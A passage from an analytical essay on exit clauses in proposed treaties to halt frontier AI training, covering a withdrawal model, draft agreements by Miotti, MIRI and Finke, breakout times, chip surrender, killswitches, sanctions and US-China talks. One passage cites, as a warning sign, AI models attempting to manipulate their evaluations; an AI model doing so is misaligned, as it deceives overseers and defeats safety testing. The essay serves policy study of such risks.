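North Korea had a large G and a small M. Its estimate of p probably fell between its two announcements. In March 1993 it predicted collective sanctions, but the Security Council had imposed none by January 2003, so North Korea then had good reason to expect little. Even ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, seems to have overestimated p. In a December 2003 interview that Helfer quotes, he said that leaving the treaty "does not get them off the hook of the Security Council", and that the Council could intervene early. The Council did not impose sanctions for almost three more years.

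The end of oil deliveries in late 2002 also lowered M, although the oil came from the Agreed Framework, not the NPT. In the example, cutting M from 10 to zero raises the threshold of p for staying from 0.5 to 0.625.

The IAEA board found against North Korea in April 1993 even though the country had already given notice of withdrawal. This was less reckless than the simple rule suggests, because the body should count only the extra chance of exit that its finding causes. If a state that has announced its departure will leave with a chance of 0.4 anyway, and a finding raises this to 0.5, the body's expected loss from the finding is a tenth of l, which is 3, rather than half of l. Obedience is still worth 5 on average, so the finding is worthwhile even with r = 0. A state that gives notice before the finding weakens its own threat to leave. The board's legal duty to report non-compliance also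 made staying silent a worse option.

WHO's case depends on r. WHO accused nobody, and the United States left partly because WHO had been mild towards China. If silence about one member has a one-in-five chance of driving out another, whose departure would also be a loss of 30, that risk alone makes r equal to 6.

Suppose two rivals matter equally to the body, and it has sound evidence against one of them. If the accused is as likely to leave over a finding as the other is over silence, the body's expected loss is the same either way. But a finding might be obeyed, so the body should make it. This is encouraging for a halt body caught between the United States and China, but it depends on the evidence being sound, since a false accusation could lose a member and gain nothing. The two chances are also unlikely to be equal in practice, because the accused can leave as soon as the body makes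 a finding, while its rival can't leave over the body's silence until it learns that a finding was withheld.

### Cheating instead of leaving

The model lets a state choose only between obeying and leaving, and most game-theoretic models of treaties are similarly narrow. Helfer complains that scholars have used the word "defection" for both breaking a treaty and leaving it, although cheating is usually secret and leaving is public and legal.

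A state that mainly wants to carry on training should prefer secret cheating to leaving, unless inspections make cheating impractical. A cheater keeps the benefits of membership, and the other members can respond only if they find out. This fits North Korea, which gave notice of withdrawal only after Blix demanded access to the hidden sites. Better inspections would therefore lead some members of a halt to leave instead of cheating. The designers of a halt should accept this, because the other members can respond to a departure they know about.

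Helfer offers another reason to leave openly. In some disputes every state wants a common rule but they disagree about which one, as with postal rates or radio frequencies. Nobody gains by secretly breaking such a rule, so a state that wants a different one gives notice of withdrawal and uses the notice period to bargain. Threats to withdraw tend to work well in such disputes, which may explain the American success with the Universal Postal Union. These disputes offer little guidance about a state that wants to train a forbidden model, since that state gains by breaking the rule, whatever the rule is.

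Helfer also describes a 1984 experiment in which players in a game that rewarded selfishness could cooperate, defect, or take a fixed payment and leave. Defectors left more often than cooperators. The experimenters had expected the opposite, since cooperators were earning less, and they attributed the result to the cooperators' sense of obligation to the group. Governments may behave differently from volunteers playing for small sums, but the result is a reason to doubt that the most conscientious members would be the first to abandon a halt.

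### Members that react to one another

The model treats p as a fixed number, but p depends on many governments deciding at the same time. Helfer explains that a penalty they all favour may never come, because punishing a state is a burden and each government would rather another took it on. A powerful state sometimes solves the problem by acting alone. American law allowed trade penalties against countries that ignored the whaling commission's rules, including countries that had left it. Yet Helfer, writing in 2005, cited studies showing that the United States had never imposed trade penalties on those grounds, because it had larger interests in its relations with countries such as Japan and Russia. So p was close to zero, although the potential harm S was considerable.

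One response to a state leaving an AI halt needs no such sacrifice. If one leading state resumes training, its rival will want to do the same, so p is close to 1 without any coordination. In the example, a state certain of retaliation expects to lose 90 and gain 50 by leaving, so it stays. But this deters only a government that fears a race. One that expects to win may put S at 30, in which case it leaves even if it is sure the others will respond.

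The same response gives the body more to lose, because one departure could end the whole halt. If l goes from 30 to 100, the limit on q falls from 0.4 to about 0.15. The body will be more timid, even though its members are less likely to leave. Some treaties make this response automatic by ending if membership falls below a set number, which protects the remaining members from carrying the burden alone. For an AI halt, such a rule would make retaliation certain, but it would also let any leading state end the halt for everyone.

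Some states' bargaining positions will also change over time. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) uses the concessions governments make to reach agreement with a rising state to explain why treaties among many states tend to be easier to leave than treaties between two. An AI halt would have many parties but would depend mostly on two, so its drafters have less reason to copy the easy exits of large treaties.

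### Leaders and voters

In the model, a state has one set of interests, but in practice particular people decide whether to leave. According to Helfer, the conventional view in American law is that a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress, provided the treaty allows it. But Congress can cause a breach, for instance by refusing to fund something the treaty requires. Leaving can also satisfy groups at home that dislike the treaty, so for the leader who decides, G includes votes and approval, while much of S may fall on a successor.

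A long notice period changes this calculation in two ways. The leader wins applause when announcing the exit, which makes giving notice attractive even if the state never leaves. But the delay also leaves time for an election, and a new leader may reverse the decision, as Biden did after the first American notice to WHO. Trump also announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but its terms delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. The country rejoined under Biden after 107 days outside the agreement.

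Binding a state for years also takes a choice away from its voters. *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim, 2025) examines this tension in investment treaties, which differ widely in how long they bind a government after it decides to leave. The tension would be greater in an AI halt, because voters might elect a government on a promise to resume training.

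### Findings that reach other governments

A finding can be useful even if the target ignores it or leaves, because other governments learn from it. They can tighten export controls or open negotiations of their own, as the United States did with North Korea in 1993. If informing other governments is worth 8 to the body whatever the target does, the limit on q rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

In an AI halt the information could also do harm. An American government might use a finding that China had trained a forbidden model to justify resuming its own training. If that possibility means an average loss of 8 for the body, the limit falls to 0.2. The value of informing others thus depends on what they are likely to do, and a body may keep quiet about one member because it fears how another will react.

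A partial remedy is to require inspectors to send their measurements to all members on a fixed schedule, whether or not the board accuses a state of a violation. The board could still soften its finding, but it could not hide the evidence for one. It would also find silence harder to justify, because every member would have the measurements.

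## What draft agreements to halt AI say about a state that leaves

A treaty to halt AI can make leaving easier or harder through its notice period, what it requires a departing state to hand over, and what it allows the other members to do to that state afterwards. Researchers have published several drafts since 2023, and their exit terms differ widely. No government has adopted any of the drafts.

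### Exit terms in the drafts

The oldest of these drafts, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is also the closest to existing arms treaties. It would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. A member could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests, the same test as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The member would send its notice and reasons to the UN Secretary-General. It would not have to give up any hardware, and the draft sets no consequences for leaving.

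Two years later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably be catastrophic, published a much stricter draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. It sets the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for new training runs, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025.

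A member of MIRI's agreement could leave if it met the same "extraordinary events" test and gave twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to help the others certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would also have to move its large clusters of AI chips, and assets such as chip-making equipment, out of its territory into approved hands, or make them permanently unusable. After it left, the others could still take "Protective Actions" against it, up to military force, if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a state to give up hardware goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. But their clause is looser than the NPT's in one respect, because the departing state need not give reasons or notify the Security Council.

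Finke proposes an agreement that ends after five years unless the members extend it. If by then they had not agreed on the conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend it by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. But Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

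| Draft | Who would run the halt | Notice period | What the departing state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | An agency that members promise to negotiate later | Six months | State its reasons |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | A council of the United States and China, with technical staff | Twelve months | Surrender or disable its AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| Finke (2026) | A new organisation, which proposes when to relax the limits | Four months, or no exit clause | Cite extraordinary events |

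The Existential Risk Observatory published another proposal in 2025, by Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors. Under their proposed treaty, a network of AI safety institutes could pause AI development if the risks became unacceptable. Their summary covers audits, information security and the power to order a pause, but not withdrawal.

Finke's four-month notice period and MIRI's twelve-month one differ because they are meant to protect different states. Finke imagines an outside state that acquires enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that had to wait longer before resuming training might lose its lead. Four months is therefore roughly the longest wait that a worried member could accept. MIRI's twelve months give the remaining members time to make sure that the departing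 state is harmless.

A treaty could not easily serve both purposes. Leaving would help a member stay ahead of an outsider only if the member still had its chips, and under MIRI's terms it would have spent the year giving them up. Scher and colleagues would deal with the outsider directly, by denying it chips and, if that failed, sabotaging or destroying its project. Finke more cautiously assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's progress. Some history supports Finke. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defence against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, so his complaint was about threats from outside the treaty.

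Finke's argument for having no exit clause is weaker. It relies on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and on the disputes that exit clauses caused in other agreements, including the NPT. But the naval treaty did have an exit clause, and Japan used it. The treaty is better evidence for a minimum term than for no exit. (Finke also gives the NPT's notice period as six months. It is three, so Finke's four months would be slightly longer than the NPT's notice, not shorter.)

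### Who could accuse the United States or China

Under Miotti's treaty, nobody would be responsible for making adverse findings until the members had negotiated the creation of an agency. Each state would report suspected dangerous AI projects to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes.

MIRI's draft has a full procedure for handling suspected violations. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work of tracking chips and checking their use. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would oversee it. A government that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation, due within five days. If the explanation was not good enough, the accuser could take the matter to the Council. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware,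 call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

Either of the two founding members could probably block a finding against itself. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions, and Article XI, which covers violations, sets no separate voting rule and does not require an accused member to stand aside. The draft doesn't define "proactive", so a lawyer could argue that the word doesn't cover judging a past violation. However, MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the Council as performing its governance functions "by unanimous consensus", which supports the view that these judgments need consensus too.

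The League of Nations avoided this problem in 1933 by not counting Japan's vote on Japan's own conduct. That would not work in a council of two, because without China's vote, the United States would be judging China alone. With more members, the Council could exclude the accused state from the vote, but each new member would also get a veto if the consensus rule stayed.

The rules for surprise inspections have the same weakness. Under MIRI's Article X, a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, and the inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under that convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, so a suspected state cannot block one with its own vote.

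A veto protects the two founders less in other parts of the draft. Any declared training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either government can stop the other's run by refusing to sign. The technical body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments. China could therefore block a Council finding that it had cheated, but it could not keep the technical body's evidence from the United States. Under Article XII, a single member can take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", without waiting for a finding.

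Neither founder would need to threaten to leave to avoid a finding, because it could vote against it. The founder more likely to leave is the one whose accusation the other blocked. The accuser was the one that left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union banned most of their medium-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying Russia was not complying. In an AI halt, the two founders could also agree on a finding against another member, such as France or India, which would have no vote on it and so would have more reason to threaten to leave.

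The Director-General would have one power that resembles an emergency declaration. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General could lower the training limits at once, without the Council's approval. The new limits would take effect before either founder could prepare an objection, and would lapse after thirty days unless both agreed to keep them. The two founders together could also dismiss the Director-General. The power to lower limits might work better than a power to accuse, since neither founder would have to admit wrongdoing to accept the new limits.

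Another way around the veto is to agree on the triggers in advance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments choose warning signs and commit to slowing or pausing specified work when those signs appear. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, and increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. A government would find it harder to bargain over a pause it had already accepted than over a new accusation. But somebody would still have to decide whether the warning signs had appeared. Inspectors could measure an unusual increase in chip use, another of her examples, but governments could easily dispute whether attempts at manipulation had become "increasingly sophisticated."

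### How quickly a state could train a forbidden model

The breakout time depends above all on whether the departing state keeps its chips. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs at most 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format they use. Chips in a real training run are much slower, partly because they wait for data from one another. The times below assume that they reach 40 percent of the maximum, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each. The MIRI team estimates that sixteen H100s could do 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, which implies about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and would make every time below about 60 percent shorter.

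With 100,000 chips, the calculation is:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

A state that kept 100,000 chips could reach MIRI's training ceiling in seven hours and do ten times that much training in about three days. Smaller stocks would take proportionally longer but are easier to hide.

| H100s kept | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | How easily others could find them, according to Scher and colleagues |
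|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Probably easily |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | No monitoring required |

These times cover only the computation, and a team would also need to prepare data, run experiments and recover from failures. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is also not unusual. According to MIRI's summary, about 30 models exceeded that size as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4. A state that wanted something well beyond existing models might need 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the same 100,000 chips about 290 days. The other members would then have most of a year to respond, although a state with a million chips could finish in a month.

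Better algorithms would shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace for three years despite the halt, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 2.7 × 10²⁶. They would therefore also restrict research into algorithms, though such a rule is much harder to police than one about chips.

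The draft's disputes procedure is fast for diplomacy but slower than some of these runs. A government that asked for an explanation first might wait five days for it, then for the Council's decision, and then up to 24 hours for access to the site. By then a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could have passed the ceiling twice over. The accuser could avoid the five-day wait by asking for an inspection first, but it would still need the Council's consent. The problem is smaller at declared sites, where inspectors and instruments would be present continuously and the government could not remove them unnoticed.

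A state that has given up its chips would probably have a breakout time of several years, compared with days or months for a state that kept them. Finke gives four months for the fastest large data centre built so far and twelve months for the fastest planned at gigawatt scale, but both figures are for a builder that already has the chips, which the departing state would not. Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to anyone outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world's existing chips and the supply chain behind them were gone, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. A single departing state could probably do it sooner, since factories would still exist elsewhere and it might smuggle or buy from them.

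The draft would also let the Council cap the world's annual production of AI chips, to keep any member from building up a stock that would shorten its breakout time. Members could sell each other chip-making equipment only if the Council agreed by consensus, after assessing the risk that the buyer would withdraw. Scher and colleagues particularly worry about a state that joins, builds up its own chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then leaves.

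### Surrendering the chips

Most treaty penalties raise S in the leaving condition G > pS + M, where S is the harm that other states do to a state that leaves. A requirement to surrender chips instead lowers G, what a state gains by leaving, because a government without chips can't train a large model. The requirement would strongly deter leaving if states obeyed it.

One objection is that a government that leaves to train a forbidden model will not hand over the means of training it. A state willing to spend a year dismantling its data centres under supervision is probably not the one the others fear. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and use North Korea as their example. North Korea was still bound to admit inspectors when it expelled them in December 2002.

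The clause would still be useful against a state that ignored it. As with inspections that continue after exit, the other states could point to a plain breach, and here inspectors could report it before the state had legally left. This would work only if the treaty had intermediate deadlines. MIRI's draft sets only a twelve-month deadline, so a state could do nothing for most of the year and claim it was about to comply.

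It is also unclear who would take the chips. The draft sends them to places the Executive Council approves, but if the United States or China were leaving, it would still sit on the Council during the notice period and could presumably reject every proposed destination. A parallel version of the clause, *Article XV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids part of this problem by having an international agency supervise instead. Neither government would want to hand its best chips to the other, so the one leaving would probably have to destroy them.

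Surrendering the chips would also be expensive. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so replacing 100,000 would cost about $3 billion, excluding the buildings. Private companies own many of these chips, which also run permitted AI services that businesses and the public use every day. For the earlier step of gathering chips into monitored sites, Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could use its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. A government leaving a treaty to gain more freedom in AI would struggle to justify taking chips in order to destroy them.

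A severe exit clause may discourage governments from joining. MIRI replies that staying out would have disadvantages too. In a post about states outside the agreement, it proposes that members deny outsiders chips, ban imports of their AI services and offer joiners the use of members' computing clusters. These measures might persuade most countries, but they depend on the United States and China having already joined. Neither could put the same pressure on the other before there was an agreement.

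Finally, a state that surrendered its chips would keep its researchers, its methods and the files of every model it had trained, including any trained in secret. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, and clusters of up to sixteen H100s would be exempt.

### Chips that can run AI but not train it

If it is unrealistic to expect a state to surrender its chips as it leaves, a treaty could make them less useful for training while the state is still a member. MIRI's draft would let the technical body limit how fast chips exchange data. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one (*inference*). Chips with slow connections could therefore still run models for users but would be of little use for a large training run.

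Limiting the speed of connections between chips would cost the owners much less than giving up the chips, and inspectors could check the limit by looking at the cables. But a government that had stockpiled faster connections could install them after expelling the inspectors, which would probably add only weeks or months to its breakout time. A limit built into the chip would be harder to undo, but it would have to withstand engineers who had the chips and plenty of time to work on them.

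Research could also erode the distinction between inference and training chips. If developers learned to train well across slow connections, chips restricted to inference could be used for training again, which is one reason the draft restricts research into distributed training. The restriction also does not address dangerous uses of inference. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. By September 2026, however, according to Wagman, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was citing accelerating AI-assisted AI development as a reason to slow down. A state that left with inference-only chips and a strong model could use them to do research, even if it could not train a successor right away.

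### Shared shutdown keys

Hardware could also let other members act within hours of an exit. The MIRI commentary suggests that the United States and China could install mutual killswitches in their data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, new chips would contain locks that need regular approval from several governments. If a state left, the others would withhold approval, and its chips would stop working.

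The licensing version's advantage over the rest of the draft is that it punishes an exit by default. No vote is needed, and one government's refusal is enough. The mechanism that restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 worked the same way. By contrast, the main text of MIRI's draft includes a remote switch that lets the Executive Council disable chips when it cannot verify compliance, but a founding member could presumably veto the switch's use against itself.

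Chip controls that could withstand a state trying to defeat them covertly are not ready. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that developing them would take two to five years, and they know of no significant progress since then. Fitting the controls to existing chips might take another one or two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips. Until then, the owner of a chip could probably bypass its controls. The two-to-five-year estimate also assumes an opponent who would face major consequences if caught. A state that had openly left the agreement would no longer be hiding, and could take its chips apart in a laboratory.

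Governments might object even if the locks were perfect, because each would be giving its main rival the power to turn off computers that its companies, and perhaps its hospitals and armed forces, depended on. In a crisis over something unrelated, such as Taiwan, one side could use the switch as a weapon, and fear of this might push the other to act first. Hackers or terrorists might also get hold of a key. A switch that shuts chips down temporarily would be less dangerous than a permanent one, and several governments could share the key. But each additional government whose consent is required makes it more likely that an ally of the departing state will block a shutdown.

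Another option in the commentary is to put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner left the agreement. This would prevent a state from tampering with its own chips, though the owner might pressure or threaten the host. Both great powers would also have to accept having their most valuable computers outside their control.

### Sanctions and force

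Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement allows sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the Security Council before anything more drastic. Economic pressure could be unusually effective when it targets chips. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print their finest features. If a state were cut off from both, its stock of chips would shrink as they wore out.

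A ban on chip sales would take years to weaken a state that leaves, while a state with 100,000 chips needs only days to exceed the ceiling. The ban would matter much more to a state that had already surrendered its chips. It would be easier to organise against China than against the United States, because most of the key chip companies are in the United States or countries close to it. But China has an emerging chip industry and would have a reason to develop it if it expected to be cut off.

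The commentary cites Resolution 1718, which imposed Security Council sanctions on North Korea, to show that a state can face penalties after it leaves a treaty. The precedent is mixed, because the sanctions came 45 months after North Korea left and, as Scher and colleagues concede, did not stop its weapons programme. Legally, though, the draft is stronger than the default rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, because it keeps a state answerable for what it does after leaving and warns members in advance.

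If sanctions failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the departing state's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft would require the attacker to publish its purpose and targets, state when it would stop and limit harm to civilians, and would bar it from seeking territory or a change of government. The Council would review the action afterwards, but if the attacker were the United States or China, it could probably block any finding against itself.

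The case for writing the threat of force into an agreement is that states might use force anyway, and that a clear warning deters better than a vague one. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 although no treaty clause provided for it. A written rule could also restrain an attacker by ruling out purposes such as conquest.

The objections are serious, though. The attacker would judge for itself whether its evidence was "credible", and might rely on intelligence it would not share. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers armed attacks, and it is doubtful that a training run could count as one. Members would promise not to treat such strikes as provocation, but a government whose data centres had been bombed would be unlikely to keep that promise. Above all, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. A threat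 by either to bomb the other's data centres would either not be believable or would risk a war as bad as many of the dangers the halt is meant to prevent.

The threat of force is more believable against a smaller state than against a founder. If one of the two founders leaves, the other will most likely resume training. MIRI concedes in its post about states outside the agreement that governments with their own computing hardware may abandon the agreement "and join the race instead" if they are not certain that they can stop a project.

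### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The governments that would have to agree on all this are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency channel for the two countries to report serious AI incidents to each other. By mid-November the channel was not yet working and officials were still relying on direct contact, according to VOA (2026), the American government's broadcaster, which cited Reuters. Bessent said the two sides would use that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

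After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA later reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Because the understanding is unwritten, neither government can give notice of leaving it or easily show that the other has broken it.

An incident channel would nevertheless be a sensible start. A country that reports an accident warns of a danger without accusing anyone, and a government has little reason to leave an arrangement that requires so little of it. MIRI's own plan for reaching its treaty begins with joint declarations and limited information sharing, followed by secure channels between officials, and only then by limits on training and tests of how to verify them. The two governments have not finished the early steps, and nothing in the reports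 from Shenzhen suggests that they discussed a ceiling on training.

Other American policies seem to work against a shared halt. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from smuggling, theft and economic coercion. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Export controls of this kind give Washington some of the leverage that MIRI would use against a departing state, but they also give Beijing a reason to build its own chips before it negotiates.

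Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, a word his administration now uses for AI in general. He has also said the technology has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Some American politicians want much stricter limits, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A later president or Congress might therefore take a different view, as Biden did over the World Health Organization.

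An American president might accept a council of two more readily than a larger international organisation, because he would share control with only one other government and could veto the council's decisions.
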